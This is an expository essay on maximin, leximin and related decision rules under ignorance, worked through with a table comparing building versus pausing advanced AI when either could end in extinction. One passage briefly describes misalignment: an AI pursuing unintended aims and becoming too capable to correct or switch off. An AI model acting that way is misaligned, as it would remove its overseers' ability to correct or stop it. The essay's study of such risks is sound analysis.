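# Leximin and tie-breaking when every option could end in catastrophe

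## Why worst-case reasoning stalls when both building and pausing could end in extinction

Maximin is the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. It is meant for cases where the chooser can list each option's possible outcomes but cannot say how likely they are. The rule is most attractive when a mistake would be irreversible, and philosophers have defended versions of it for climate change and other large dangers. But it gives no ranking when two options have equally bad worst outcomes. The choice between building much more capable artificial intelligence (AI) and pausing its development may be such a case, because either course could conceivably end in human extinction.

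Leximin, short for "lexicographic maximin", extends maximin to ties like the one between building and pausing, where the worst outcome of either is extinction. A chooser who uses it compares the worst outcomes first, then the second-worst if those tie, and so on until a difference appears. It is hard to say whether a difference lower down the list should settle a choice with stakes this high.

### Options, states and outcomes

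Decision theory breaks a choice into options, states and outcomes. Options are the things the chooser can do, and states are the ways the world might be that the chooser does not control. The option and the state together determine the outcome. In an example from Peterson's *An Introduction to Decision Theory*, Columbus could sail west in 1492 or stay in the Canary Islands. Sailing would make him rich and famous if his theory of the earth's size was true, famous but not rich if some other land lay in the way, and dead if there was no land. Staying would preserve the status quo in all three states.

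Peterson calls a choice a decision under risk when the chooser knows the probabilities. In a decision under ignorance, the chooser can list the possible states but has no probabilities to assign to them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* instead calls this situation "uncertainty" and keeps "ignorance" for cases where even the list of outcomes is incomplete.

Peterson illustrates ignorance with Louis Washkansky, who in 1967 agreed to become the first person to receive a transplanted human heart. His surgeon had tried the method only on animals and could not meaningfully estimate its chance of success. Doctors have since followed thousands of transplant patients, and the resulting survival statistics have made the same choice a decision under risk, but nobody can compile such statistics on human extinction.

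Maximin needs only an ordinal ranking of outcomes, which a chooser can make without probabilities. Such a ranking shows which of two outcomes is better, or that they are equally good, but not how much better one is. If three outcomes are numbered 3, 4 and 5, with higher numbers for better outcomes, the difference in value between 3 and 4 need not equal the difference between 4 and 5.

### Maximin

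The mathematician Abraham Wald brought maximin into statistical decision theory in the 1940s. Sniedovich, in *Wald's Mighty Maximin*, condenses it to a slogan: "In the face of uncertainty, assume the worst!" In symbols, let p(x, s) be the payoff of option x in state s. The lowest payoff that x yields in any state is its security level, and the rule is to choose the option with the highest security level:

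max over x of [ min over s of p(x, s) ]

Under maximin, Columbus would not have sailed on from the Canaries, because he could have died at sea, while the worst outcome of staying was the status quo.

Sniedovich works through a case with three options and five states. The first option has payoffs of 5, 4, 4, 6 and 9 across the states, the second has 8, 9, 7, 1 and 2, and the third has 8, 8, 3, 7 and 5. Their security levels, or worst payoffs, are 4, 1 and 3, so maximin selects the first option, even though the third yields more in three of the five states. The same tutorial opens with an almost identical table in which the third option's 3 is a 4. The first and third options then both have a security level of 4, so maximin cannot separate them even in this simple example.

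The effect of a tie depends on how the rule is worded. In the philosopher John Rawls's version, as quoted by Sniedovich, the chooser should adopt the option whose worst outcome is superior to the worst outcomes of the others, so in a tie no option qualifies. Sniedovich's own version requires only a worst case at least as good as every rival's, so both tied options qualify. Neither version gives a reason to choose one tied option over the other.

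Maximin also has a reputation for excessive caution. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with one alternative that pays 7 or 6 and another that pays 15 or 5. Maximin selects the first, and the chooser gives up a possible 15 to avoid dropping from 6 to 5. Defenders have therefore narrowed the rule's scope. Stephen Gardiner, building on Rawls, would apply it only under four conditions:

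- knowledge of the probabilities is impossible or very insecure;
- the chooser cares little for gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees;
- the rejected options have unacceptable outcomes;
- the outcomes under consideration are realistic.

Gardiner's conditions make maximin far more plausible, but they require that at least one option guarantees an outcome the chooser can accept. If every option could end in extinction, none does, so Gardiner's defence of maximin no longer applies and maximin cannot choose between the options.

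### Building and pausing in one table

Suppose the choice is between Build, which means developing much more capable AI now, and Pause, which means halting that development. The outcome depends on which of three states holds. In U, advanced AI proves uncontrollable if anyone builds it. In O, an outside danger strikes that only advanced AI could avert. In N, neither is the case. Each outcome is scored with a number, where higher is better and 0 is extinction.

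| | U: AI uncontrollable | O: outside danger | N: neither | Worst outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Build** | 0 | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| **Pause** | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

The best outcome, 5, is the one in which people build AI they can control and no outside danger arrives. In the outcome scored 4, the danger arrives and AI averts it, at some cost. Pause scores 3 in both U and N because life goes on without advanced AI in either state, and nobody finds out whether it would have been controllable. The two zeros are extinction by uncontrolled AI and extinction by the danger that AI would have averted.

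The table's numbers are illustrative. They rank the outcomes in an order that many people might share and some would reject, and they don't reflect how likely U or O is. The table also omits a fourth state, in which AI is uncontrollable and the outside danger strikes as well. Both options would score 0 there, so including it would not change either option's worst score.

Build and Pause both have a security level of 0, so maximin ranks them equally, and the values in the other four cells cannot change that. The result would be the same if the 5 stood for an unimaginably good future and the 3s for centuries of misery just short of extinction.

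A choice between options that tie at the worst outcome can sometimes be resolved. Washkansky also faced such a tie, since he would die if the operation failed and would die in any case if he refused it. His choice was still easy, because the operation was at least as good as refusal in every state and better in the state where the method worked. Decision theorists say that such an option dominates the other. Neither Build nor Pause dominates the other, because Build is better in O and N, and Pause is better in U.

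### How the tie arises in argument

Versions of this deadlock have come up for decades in debates about the precautionary principle, the idea that society should act against serious threats before science has fully established them. Neil Manson gave a much-discussed statement of the problem in 2002. Turner and Hartzell (2004) report in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle* that Manson split every version of the principle into three parts: the damage feared, how much anyone must know about the link between the activity and the damage, and the remedy. In the version he called the catastrophe principle, the damage is catastrophe, and the mere possibility that the activity will cause it is enough to demand the remedy.

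Manson objected that the remedy might also be catastrophic. His argument has the same form as an old reply to Pascal's wager. Pascal held that the mere possibility of eternal punishment for unbelief was reason enough to believe. The reply is that, for all anyone knows, God punishes people who believe in order to escape punishment. The chapter *Pascal and decision theory* (2003) gives a modern example in which either choice could lead to extinction. In one plausible model, burning fossil fuel warms the planet until humankind dies out. In another, cutting fossil fuel use causes economic collapse, then nuclear war, then a nuclear winter that nobody survives.

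When every option could end in catastrophe, the catastrophe principle fails worse than maximin because it contradicts itself. Applied to AI, it would require a halt because building might be catastrophic, and forbid the halt because halting might be too. Maximin only produces a tie, but a tie still gives the chooser no basis for choosing.

One reply to Manson is to ignore far-fetched possibilities, as Gardiner's fourth condition does. Turner and Hartzell object that the more evidence a principle requires before a threat counts, the less it applies to the uncertain cases that people wanted it for. Another reply comes from critics of the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who argued that a strong precautionary principle prohibits both regulating and not regulating. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they answer that only severe dangers should trigger precaution, and that the harms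 of acting and of not acting are seldom balanced in practice. The first point doesn't help when both dangers are extinction. The second relies on past cases of regulation, such as asbestos, where delay did the greater harm. It would take a separate argument to show that the dangers of building and pausing AI are also unbalanced.

So the tie matters only if both routes to extinction are credible. The usual fear about building superintelligence, roughly AI that far surpasses people in general ability, is misalignment, in which the system pursues aims people did not intend and becomes too capable for them to correct or switch off. The fear about pausing is that other dangers grow while people lack the most powerful means of meeting them. Bostrom (2026) presents both risks in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* and sees no "risk-free baseline", because forgoing superintelligence leaves humanity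 exposed to existential risk that "looks set to increase" as other powerful technologies emerge. Bostrom mentions new bioweapons among the dangers that aligned AI could counter.

Bostrom writes that superintelligence could remove or reduce many other risks, which is somewhat weaker than the table's assumption that nothing else would work in state O. Bostrom also remarks that if nobody builds advanced AI, everyone dies, but this refers to the ordinary deaths of people now alive. The table gives a 3 to a world in which each generation dies and another follows. Pause scores 0 only if humanity ends, so someone who thinks vaccines, treaties or shelters would always leave survivors has grounds to dispute that score.

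### A worst-case rule applied to the AI pause

In August 2026, *From Cluelessness to Clarity* applied a worst-case rule directly to pausing AI and arrived at a tie. The essay was written for a competition accompanying *Cluelessness Critiques Week* (2026) on the EA Forum, a discussion site for people trying to work out how to do the most good. Aldred and Tremlett (2026), in *Results*, counted 76 entries; this one did not reach the judges' shortlist. The event addressed Anthony DiGiovanni's argument that the far-reaching consequences of our actions are too obscure to justify preferring a pause to continued development, or the reverse. The essay proposed asking instead which option has the less bad worst case.

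The essay's own test case shows that this question doesn't always have an answer, although the essay introduces it as if it did. If development continues, the worst case is that someone builds and deploys a misaligned system before anyone notices the fault. If responsible developers pause, reckless ones carry on, and the work that piles up during the pause comes out all at once when it ends, with less time to handle it carefully. The author judges that the two worst cases "reach the same place". In the essay, the pause fails and misaligned AI is the worst case either way, whereas in the running table a pause prevents the AI disaster and the danger comes from elsewhere.

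The author then asks how far each worst case can be reduced. The essay argues that people should keep trying to reduce each one until further action brings no improvement or they run out of things to try, and it calls that point the "floor". Continued development could include testing, monitoring and staged release, while a pause could be used to develop tools, agreements and rules for safety and control. The author holds that even after both options reach their floors, understanding the steps taken can give people confidence in one of them.

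This is sensible advice about preparing for danger, but it is no longer maximin. Maximin compares a fixed set of options by their worst outcomes, while the search for a floor creates new options. Maximin could rank one of these, "build with monitoring", but only by its worst outcome, which is still 0 because monitoring can fail in state U. Testing and monitoring mostly make extinction less likely, but likelihood doesn't affect a maximin ranking, and neither do effort and understanding. The essay ends with the tie unresolved and "some clarity" about it.

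When the worst case of both building and pausing scores 0, a chooser who wants to rank them has to add something to maximin or dispute the scores. Leximin moves on to the next-worst outcomes when the worst ones tie, so it compares what each option offers when it does not end in extinction. Another approach is to bring probabilities back in and prefer the option that makes extinction less likely. Bostrom's rule of thumb "maxipok", which is to maximise the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, does this, but it requires at least a rough comparison of the odds, and the chooser turned to maximin because they lacked one. A chooser could also deny that the worst cases are equally bad. Extinction by uncontrolled AI and extinction by an engineered plague might differ in how much people suffer beforehand or in what survives, in which case they should not both have been scored 0.

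## How leximin compares second-worst outcomes

To compare two options by leximin, a chooser lists each option's outcomes in every state and orders each list from worst to best. If the worst outcomes differ, the chooser prefers the option whose worst outcome is better, as under maximin. If they are equal, the chooser compares the second-worst outcomes, then the third-worst, and so on, and prefers the option with the better outcome at the first position where the lists differ. The options are equally good only if the lists match at every position.

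In the running table, Build yields 0 in U, 4 in O and 5 in N, which are already in order from worst to best. Pause yields 3, 0 and 3, which sort to 0, 3, 3.

| Position | Build | Pause | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst | 0 | 0 | equal |
| Second-worst | 4 | 3 | Build is better |
| Third-worst | 5 | 3 | not needed |

Leximin chooses Build when it compares the second-worst outcomes, because a world in which AI averts the outside danger with some losses scores higher than a world without advanced AI. The outcome scored 5, which people hoping for advanced AI most want, doesn't affect the choice.

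Someone who rates life without advanced AI more highly can get the opposite verdict. Suppose Pause scores 5 in both U and N. Its list is then 0, 5, 5, which beats Build's 0, 4, 5 at the second position. If Pause scores 4 in both states instead, the second-worst outcomes tie, and Build wins at the third position by 5 to 4. So if Pause has the same outcome in U and N, leximin ranks it above Build only when that outcome is better than 4.

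### The definition for any number of states

Suppose there are n states. Write x[1] for the worst outcome of option x, x[2] for the second-worst, and so on up to x[n], repeating an outcome as many times as it occurs. Fortemps and Pirlot (2004), in *Conjoint axiomatization of Min, DiscriMin and LexiMin*, give a definition that amounts to this:

x is better than y if, for some position k, x[k] > y[k], and x[j] = y[j] for every j < k

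Fortemps and Pirlot had in mind choices with several criteria, such as assigning jobs to workers, but the definition works the same way with states in place of criteria. They point out that the ranking is complete, meaning it covers every pair of options, and transitive, meaning that if A ranks at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, then A ranks at least as high as C.

Counting instead of sorting gives the same ranking. Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel (1989), in *An Overview of Lexicographic Choice Under Uncertainty*, count the states in which each option yields the lowest payoff level, and the option with fewer such states wins. If the counts are equal, they compare the counts at the next level up. Build and Pause each yield 0 in one state, and neither yields 1 or 2 in any state. Pause yields 3 in two states and Build in none, so Build wins.

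The running table omits a fourth state, in which both dangers occur. Including it would give each option a second zero. Build's list would then be 0, 0, 4, 5 and the other option's 0, 0, 3, 3, so Build would win at the third position instead of the second.

Like maximin, leximin needs only an ordinal ranking of outcomes. But maximin requires the chooser only to identify each option's worst outcome and compare those, while leximin may require a ranking of every outcome in the table, including outcomes that belong to different states. To rank Build above Pause, the chooser has to judge that surviving the outside danger with AI's help is better than an undisturbed life without AI.

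### Dominated options

Louis Washkansky's choice about his heart transplant shows a plainer fault in maximin, which leximin repairs. Score death as 0 and recovery as 5.

| | Method works | Method fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Operation** | 5 | 0 |
| **Refusal** | 0 | 0 |

The operation's possible outcomes are worth 0 and 5, while refusal is worth 0 either way. The operation therefore dominates refusal, but maximin ranks the two equally because both have a worst outcome of 0, so it permits a patient to refuse. Leximin breaks the tie by comparing the second-worst outcomes, and it ranks the operation higher.

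This repair always works. If one option dominates another, its rearranged list is at least as good at every position and better at some position, so the first difference between the lists must favour it.

Fortemps and Pirlot show the same fault in a larger example, with five workers and five tasks. One assignment satisfies the workers to degrees 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6. Another satisfies them to degrees 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.7, which is better for two workers and worse for none. Maximin counts both as optimal because no assignment can raise the first worker above 0.4. Researchers call this the "drowning effect". Maximin ignores every difference above a bad entry that nobody can improve, as it does with extinction when it compares Build and Pause.

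### From people to states

Leximin began as a rule about people's welfare, which Gustafsson (2022), in *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature*, traces to a note in the economist Amartya Sen's 1970 book *Collective Choice and Social Welfare*. It is the lexical version of Rawls's difference principle, which judges social arrangements by how well the worst-off people fare. If two arrangements are equally good for the worst-off, the lexical version favours the one that is better for the second-worst-off, and so on. Sen, in *Welfare Inequalities and Rawlsian Axiomatics*, calls this Rawls's lexicographic maximin rule and derives it from axioms.

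The economist Eric Maskin applied results about this rule to decisions under ignorance in *Decision-Making Under Ignorance with Implications for Social Choice* (1979). His proofs treat each state as a person and each option as a social arrangement, so the payoff of an option in a state becomes that person's welfare under that arrangement. The formulas still hold after this translation, but some of the reasons for accepting them no longer apply.

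All the people in a society exist together, so when nothing more can be done for the worst-off person, the second-worst-off person still has a claim to help. But only one state ever holds. If U holds and people have chosen Build, everyone dies, and it helps nobody that Build would have scored 4 in O. The motive for using leximin across states must therefore be prudence rather than fairness. A chooser who can't secure a better worst outcome tries to secure a better second-worst one. Rawls (1974), in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, calls the maximin criterion of equity and the maximin rule for uncertainty "two very different things" and defends the criterion of equity without relying on the rule for uncertainty. So a good argument for the lexical difference principle does not by itself justify using leximin to choose between Build and Pause.

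Leximin also ignores which person or state gets each outcome. This is impartiality when comparing people, since it shouldn't matter whether the worst-off person is Anna or Ben. But it also means that extinction in state U counts exactly as much as extinction in state O. Under Gustafsson's corresponding principle, the chooser may swap the outcomes of two states only if they judge that neither state is more probable than the other. Someone who thinks U is more likely than O, even if they can't put a number on either, has a reason to reject the swap and therefore leximin's verdict.

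There is also a definite number of people, while the number of states depends on how the chooser divides up the possibilities. Gustafsson notes that leximin's ranking can change when the chooser splits one state into two.

Leximin is in one respect easier to apply to states than to people. Ranking the members of a society from worst-off to best-off requires comparing one person's welfare with another's, which many economists have thought impossible. A chooser facing Build and Pause only has to rank the outcomes by a single standard, though that may still be hard when the outcomes are whole futures.

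### A version that ignores repetition

Some authors use "leximin" for a different procedure, which compares sets of outcomes instead of lists. A set records which outcomes an option could have but not how many states lead to each. Pattanaik and Peleg (1984), in *An Axiomatic Characterization of the Lexicographic Maximin Extension of an Ordering*, defend this approach partly on the ground that any list of states is somewhat arbitrary. In their example, a farmer who expects between 5 and 40 inches of rain could divide that range into inadequate, adequate and excessive rain, or in endless other ways. Pattanaik and Peleg add that someone facing very many states may be unable or unwilling to work through them all.

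Two sets may differ in size, so Pattanaik and Peleg pad the end of the shorter list with zeros. This requires every real outcome to score above 0. Extinction scores 0 in the running table, so every score must first go up by 1, which leaves their order unchanged. Build's set is then {1, 5, 6} and Pause's is {1, 4}, because Pause's two equal outcomes count once. When 1, 5, 6 is compared with 1, 4, 0, Build wins at the second position, as it does under ordinary leximin. If Pause's original 3s become 5s, the lists are 1, 5, 6 and 1, 6, 0, and Pause wins.

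Comparing only sets of outcomes can, however, again leave an option tied with one that dominates it. Pattanaik and Peleg give the example of one action that yields 0, 0 and 2 in three states and another that yields 2, 0 and 2. The second action dominates the first, but both have the set {0, 2}, so a rule that compares only sets must rank them equally. Ordinary leximin compares 0, 0, 2 with 0, 2, 2 and chooses the second action.

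### Discrimin and the protective criterion

Discrimin, another refinement of maximin, deletes every state in which the two options have the same outcome, then applies maximin to the states that remain. The name is short for "discriminating minimum", because only the states that discriminate between the options count. *Refinements of the maximin approach to decision-making in fuzzy environment* (Dubois, Fargier and Prade, 1996) presents discrimin alongside leximin, which refines it further.

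Economists know the same rule as the protective criterion, the name under which Barberà and Jackson (1988), in *Maximin, leximin, and the protective criterion*, studied it. The two names can look like two rules because some authors describe the protective criterion by a different procedure. Fiestras-Janeiro, Borm and van Megen (1996), in *Protective Behavior in Games*, first compare the worst payoffs. If these are equal, they compare the sets of states in which each option yields that payoff:

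- if one option's set lies wholly inside the other's and is smaller, the option with the smaller set is better;
- if the sets are identical, the comparison moves up to the next-worst payoff;
- if neither set contains the other, neither option is better.

Both procedures give the same strict preferences. When two options do equally badly in the same state, both procedures discard that state and compare the options on the remaining states. Blume and colleagues define the protective criterion by the same formula that Fortemps and Pirlot use for discrimin.

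Neither procedure can choose between Build and Pause. The two options differ in all three states, so discrimin deletes nothing, and both still have a worst outcome of 0. In the other description, Build's worst payoff occurs in U and Pause's in O, and neither {U} nor {O} contains the other. If Pause's 3s are raised to 5s, the options agree in N and discrimin deletes that state, but the zeros in U and O remain. In general, discrimin cannot choose between two options when each leads to extinction in some state where the other does not, whatever the remaining scores.

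There is a reason to leave Build and Pause unranked, as discrimin does. Fortemps and Pirlot prove that discrimin is equivalent to a rule called "no reason for regret", which F. A. Behringer proposed in 1977. They explain the rule with people who receive shares of some goods. One distribution beats another if somebody gains from it and everyone who loses is still better off than the gainer would have been under the other distribution. Applied to states, the rule ranks Build above Pause only if Build improves on Pause's outcome in O or N without causing one just as bad in another state. Build fails this test because in U it turns a 3 into extinction, which is as bad as anything Pause could bring. Pause fails in O for the same reason. Leximin still ranks the two options, because it cancels one extinction against the other and compares the next-worst outcomes.

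Under discrimin, however, two options can each tie with a third without tying with each other. If an improved version of Build scores 6 instead of 5 in N, discrimin ranks it above Build, because the two differ only there, yet Pause ties with both. Gustafsson counts this as a violation of transitivity. Strict preferences under the rule remain transitive, and Congar and Maniquet (2010), in *A trichotomy of attitudes for decision-making under complete ignorance*, derive the rule from axioms that require transitivity only for strict preferences.

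These refinements can all disagree about the same two options. Blume and colleagues compare an option that yields 30, 60, 10 and 50 in four states with one that yields 30, 10, 70 and 10. Leximin ranks the first option higher because it has one 10 and the second has two. Discrimin removes the first state, where both options yield 30, and ranks them equally because each option's worst remaining outcome is 10. The set-based version compares {10, 30, 50, 60} with {10, 30, 70} and ranks the second option higher because 70 is greater than 50 at the third position.

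| Rule | Build or Pause | With Pause's 3s raised to 5s | The four-state example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | tie | tie | tie |
| Leximin | Build | Pause | first option |
| Set-based leximin | Build | Pause | second option |
| Discrimin (protective criterion) | tie | tie | tie |

The difference between leximin and the protective criterion disappears in one setting. Fiestras-Janeiro and colleagues also define a "prudent" rule, which counts bad states as leximin does instead of checking whether one set contains the other. They prove that the prudent and protective rules select the same strategies in finite games if players can randomise and judge a random strategy by its average payoff. When two strategies do badly in different states, a mixture of them does better than either. If people chose Build with probability 3/7 and Pause otherwise, the average score would be 12/7 in both U and O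 and 27/7 in N, so even maximin would prefer the mixture to both pure options. But averaging requires scores that measure how much better one outcome is than another, and the scores in the table only rank outcomes. The draw must also select either Build or Pause, and everyone still dies if it selects Build in state U.

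## Which axioms single out leximin

A chooser who wants to go beyond maximin has to pick one of its refinements. Decision theorists often compare rules using axioms, which are general conditions that a rule may or may not satisfy. One axiom is that a dominated option never ranks first. An axiomatic characterization is a proof that a particular rule is the only one that satisfies every axiom on a list.

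Given such a proof, anyone who accepts all the axioms must accept the rule, and vice versa. The proof itself gives no reason to believe the axioms. Gilboa, Postlewaite and colleagues (2019), in *What are axiomatizations good for?*, call such theorems "no more than equivalence results". They can still be useful, because axioms that look harmless one at a time sometimes have drastic consequences together.

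### Why only the best and worst outcomes may count

The mathematician John Milnor made an early study of this kind. Milnor (1951), in *Games Against Nature*, treated a decision under ignorance as a game in which the chooser picks an option and nature picks the state, and examined the axioms behind several rules for playing it. In the same year the economist Leonid Hurwicz found that a few mild conditions make most of an option's outcomes irrelevant. Kenneth Arrow and Hurwicz published a joint version in 1972. The conditions are these:

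- the ranking is transitive;
- an option that is at least as good in every state ranks at least as high;
- exchanging an option's outcomes between states makes no difference (symmetry);
- dividing one state into two with identical outcomes makes no difference (state-splitting invariance).

A rule that meets all four can depend only on each option's best and worst outcomes. The blog post *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* gives a short proof, which works as follows with the running table's numbers.

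Suppose there are two states, and two options that score (0, 5) and (5, 0). They are equally good by symmetry. If the first state is divided into two, the options become (0, 0, 5) and (5, 5, 0), which are still equally good by state-splitting invariance. By symmetry again, (5, 5, 0) is as good as (0, 5, 5). So (0, 0, 5) and (0, 5, 5) are equally good, although the second is better in one state and worse in none. Build, which scores (0, 4, 5), is at least as good as (0, 0, 5) and no better than (0, 5, 5), so all three must be equally good.

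Under these four conditions, Build would be no worse an option if AI failed to avert the outside danger and everyone died in O as well as in U.

State-splitting invariance stops the chooser from counting states. If splitting a state in two never changes the ranking, it cannot matter whether an option brings extinction in one state out of three or in two. Leximin counts states, so it violates the condition. Strong dominance also conflicts with state-splitting invariance, because (0, 5, 5) dominates (0, 0, 5) but invariance requires them to tie. Gustafsson's impossibility theorem relies on this conflict.

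Many rules remain. Maximin looks only at the worst outcome and its optimistic counterpart, maximax, only at the best. Hurwicz's own rule scores an option by a weighted average of the two:

a × best outcome + (1 − a) × worst outcome

Here a is a number between 0 and 1 that represents the chooser's optimism. Build scores 5a and Pause scores 3a, so the rule ranks Build higher unless a is 0, in which case the rule is maximin and the options tie. If Pause's 3s become 5s, both options have a worst outcome of 0 and a best of 5, so every rule in this family ties them, while leximin ranks Pause higher.

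Milnor obtained maximin itself by adding two conditions, continuity and convexity. Convexity means that if two options are equally good, an option whose scores lie halfway between theirs is at least as good. For example, (0, 0, 5) and (0, 5, 0) are equally good by symmetry, so the option halfway between them, (0, 2.5, 2.5), is at least as good as either. Lowering the best outcome from 5 to 2.5 therefore doesn't make the option worse. Repeating this step lowers it to 1.25 and so on, and continuity extends the result to the limit, where the best outcome is also 0, so only the worst outcome affects the ranking.

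### Maskin's two lists of axioms

Convexity requires scores that do more than rank outcomes, and such scores are usually constructed from a person's preferences among lotteries. Maskin found it odd to require preferences about probabilities in a theory meant for people who reject probabilities. His 1979 paper therefore derives both leximin and maximin from an ordinal ranking of outcomes.

In the table below, "axiom" marks a condition that Maskin assumes in deriving the rule. "Fails" means that the rule violates the condition.

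| Condition | Leximin | Maximin | Applied to Build and Pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering | axiom | axiom | Adding a third option does not reverse their ranking |
| Symmetry | axiom | axiom | It is equally bad for extinction to come in U or in O |
| Ordinality | axiom | axiom | Changing the scores 0, 3, 4, 5 to 0, 1, 2, 900 changes nothing |
| Weak pessimism | axiom | axiom | In at least one choice, the chooser turns down the option with the better best outcome |
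| Weak dominance | follows | axiom | An option that is better in U, O and N ranks higher |
| Strong dominance | axiom | fails | Raising Build's score in N from 5 to 6 makes Build better |
| Separability | axiom | fails | A state in which both score 0 has no influence |
| Continuity | fails | axiom | Shrinking a difference to nothing does not suddenly reverse a preference |
| State-splitting invariance | fails | axiom | Dividing U into two kinds of AI failure changes nothing |

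Milnor's name for what the table calls weak dominance was "strong domination", which can confuse readers who go back to the original papers.

Ordering covers both transitivity and independence from other options. Minimax regret, a rule that minimises the largest amount by which an option could fall short of the best available, violates independence. When only Build and Pause are available, Build's largest shortfall is 3, in U, and Pause's is 4, in O, so the rule selects Build. Adding a useless third option that scores 5 in U and 0 elsewhere raises Build's largest shortfall to 5 and leaves Pause's at 4, so the rule switches to Pause.

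Separability justifies leaving the state with both dangers out of the running table, because both options score 0 there. Maximin, by contrast, lets such a state affect a comparison. If U and N were the only states, maximin would prefer Pause, whose worst outcome would score 3. Adding a state in which everyone dies whatever people choose would make the two options tie.

Three of these axioms, symmetry, dominance and transitivity, are enough to rank Build above Pause for the scores in the running table. By symmetry, Pause is as good as an option that scores 0 in U and 3 in both O and N. Build scores 0, 4 and 5 in those states, so it dominates that option and, by transitivity, ranks above Pause. The same reasoning would rank Pause above Build if Pause's 3s were 5s, because 0, 5, 5 dominates 0, 4, 5.

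The remaining axioms matter when each ordered list is better than the other at some position. Suppose the outcome of pausing scores 4.5 in both U and N, which is better than surviving the outside danger with AI (4) but worse than having controllable AI and no danger (5). The lists are then 0, 4, 5 for Build and 0, 4.5, 4.5 for Pause. Leximin ranks Pause higher because its second-worst score is higher, but strong dominance and symmetry no longer decide between the two, because Build's best score is higher.

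Maskin's leximin theorem also requires infinitely many distinct levels of outcome, unless the chooser regards all outcomes as equally good. Maskin shows why with a rule for a world of only three levels, 0 (extinction), 3 and 5. The rule agrees with leximin except that it ranks (0, 5, 5) above (3, 3, 3), and does the same for any pair of options that differ only in this way. It satisfies all of Maskin's axioms for leximin, yet it accepts extinction in one state in exchange for the best outcome in two others. The axioms therefore don't single out leximin for someone who sorts futures only into extinction, survival and flourishing.

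Maskin's alternative theorem does not need infinitely many levels, because it adds a restricted form of state-splitting invariance. This restricted form applies only if no outcome of one option is exactly as good as an outcome of another. Leximin satisfies it, because the worst outcomes then differ and duplicating them cannot change which is worse. The exceptional rule violates it, because merging the last two states turns (0, 5, 5) and (3, 3, 3) into (0, 5) and (3, 3), and the rule then reverses its ranking. The restricted form does not constrain the ranking of Build and Pause, since both can end in extinction, which scores 0 in either case.

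### Treating states as people

Maskin's proof of the leximin theorem borrows a result about social welfare. d'Aspremont and Gevers (1977), in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, studied a planner who ranks social arrangements by how well each person fares. The central case is a conflict between two people when everyone else is equally well off under both arrangements. A narrow arrangement gives the two people welfare levels b and c, and a wide one gives them a and d, where

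a < b < c < d

The worse-off person does better under the narrow arrangement, and the better-off person does better under the wide one. Suppose the planner sides with the worse-off person once. Ordinality extends this verdict to any other four levels in the same order. Symmetry extends it to any other two people, and separability extends it to any welfare levels for the unaffected people. The planner must therefore side with the worse-off person in every such conflict.

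The same argument applies if the planner sides with the better-off person or is indifferent. But indifference leads to a contradiction. If we lower b slightly, keeping it above a, the planner would have to regard both the original narrow arrangement and the lowered one as equal to the wide arrangement, and so as equal to each other, although the original dominates the lowered one. So either the worse-off person always wins or the better-off person always wins.

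Siding with the worse-off person in every two-person conflict is enough to produce leximin, even when many people stand to lose. Compare an arrangement that gives three people 1, 9 and 9 with one that gives them 4, 6 and 6. Three steps lead from the first to the second, each of which the planner must count as an improvement:

1. From (1, 9, 9) to (2, 5, 9), the first person gains and the second loses.
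2. From (2, 5, 9) to (3, 5, 5), the first person gains again and the third loses.
3. From (3, 5, 5) to (4, 6, 6), everyone gains.

So the worst-off person prevails over both of the others, however much they lose. d'Aspremont and Gevers compare this to dictatorship, except that the dictator is a position in the ranking and not a named individual. The person in the lowest position where the two arrangements differ decides which arrangement ranks higher.

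Maskin applies this result to decisions under ignorance by treating states as persons. Strong dominance then becomes the principle that a change is an improvement if it helps someone and hurts nobody. Symmetry becomes equal treatment of persons, and separability becomes the principle that people unaffected by a choice should not influence it. Assuming infinitely many outcome levels ensures that options can produce every ordering of welfare levels the theorem needs.

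In the version where Pause scores 4.5, we can use symmetry to place both extinctions in the same state and separability to discard that state. This leaves Build with scores of 4 and 5, and Pause with 4.5 in both remaining states. A chooser who always favours the worse position picks Pause, because 4.5 is higher than 4.

A chooser who always favours the better position picks Build. This rule is leximax, which compares the best outcomes first, then the second-best, and so on. The axioms other than weak pessimism don't rule it out, because they treat good and bad symmetrically. If one reverses the order of the outcomes and then reverses the resulting ranking of options, those axioms still hold and leximin becomes leximax, so no argument from those axioms alone can justify preferring one rule to the other.

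d'Aspremont and Gevers exclude leximax by fiat, with a "minimal equity" axiom that the planner's rule is not leximax. Maskin's weak pessimism looks more modest, since it requires only a single choice in which the chooser rejects the option with the better best outcome. Because the other axioms do not allow the verdict to vary from case to case, that one choice commits the chooser to leximin everywhere. Someone who picks Pause once in the 4.5 version can never again trade a slightly worse low outcome for a much better high one. Many people who count themselves as moderately cautious would object to this, but the axioms leave no room for moderate caution.

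Maskin's proof for maximin also relies on a single cautious choice. State-splitting invariance first reduces each option to its best and worst outcomes, as in Arrow and Hurwicz's theorem. Weak pessimism then gives one case where the chooser accepts a lower best outcome to get a higher worst outcome. Ordinality extends that preference to every similar case, so the chooser always prefers the option with the higher worst outcome. Continuity makes options with equal worst outcomes tie, which is why Build and Pause tie.

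### If the scores measure amounts

When continuity replaces ordinality, separability no longer leads to worst-case reasoning. Another of Maskin's theorems uses cardinal scores, which measure how much better one outcome is than another. With these scores, ordering, strong dominance, symmetry, separability and continuity lead to the principle of insufficient reason, which gives every state equal weight and chooses the option with the highest total. Maskin's proof also uses a condition that his statement of the theorem omits. This condition, called linearity, is that multiplying all scores by the same positive number, or adding the same number to all of them, does not change the ranking.

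The proof starts from the economist Gérard Debreu's theorem that a continuous and separable ranking assigns a value to the outcome in each state and adds up the values. Symmetry ensures that outcomes are valued the same way in every state, and strong dominance ensures that better outcomes get higher values. Linearity then makes the values proportional to the scores.

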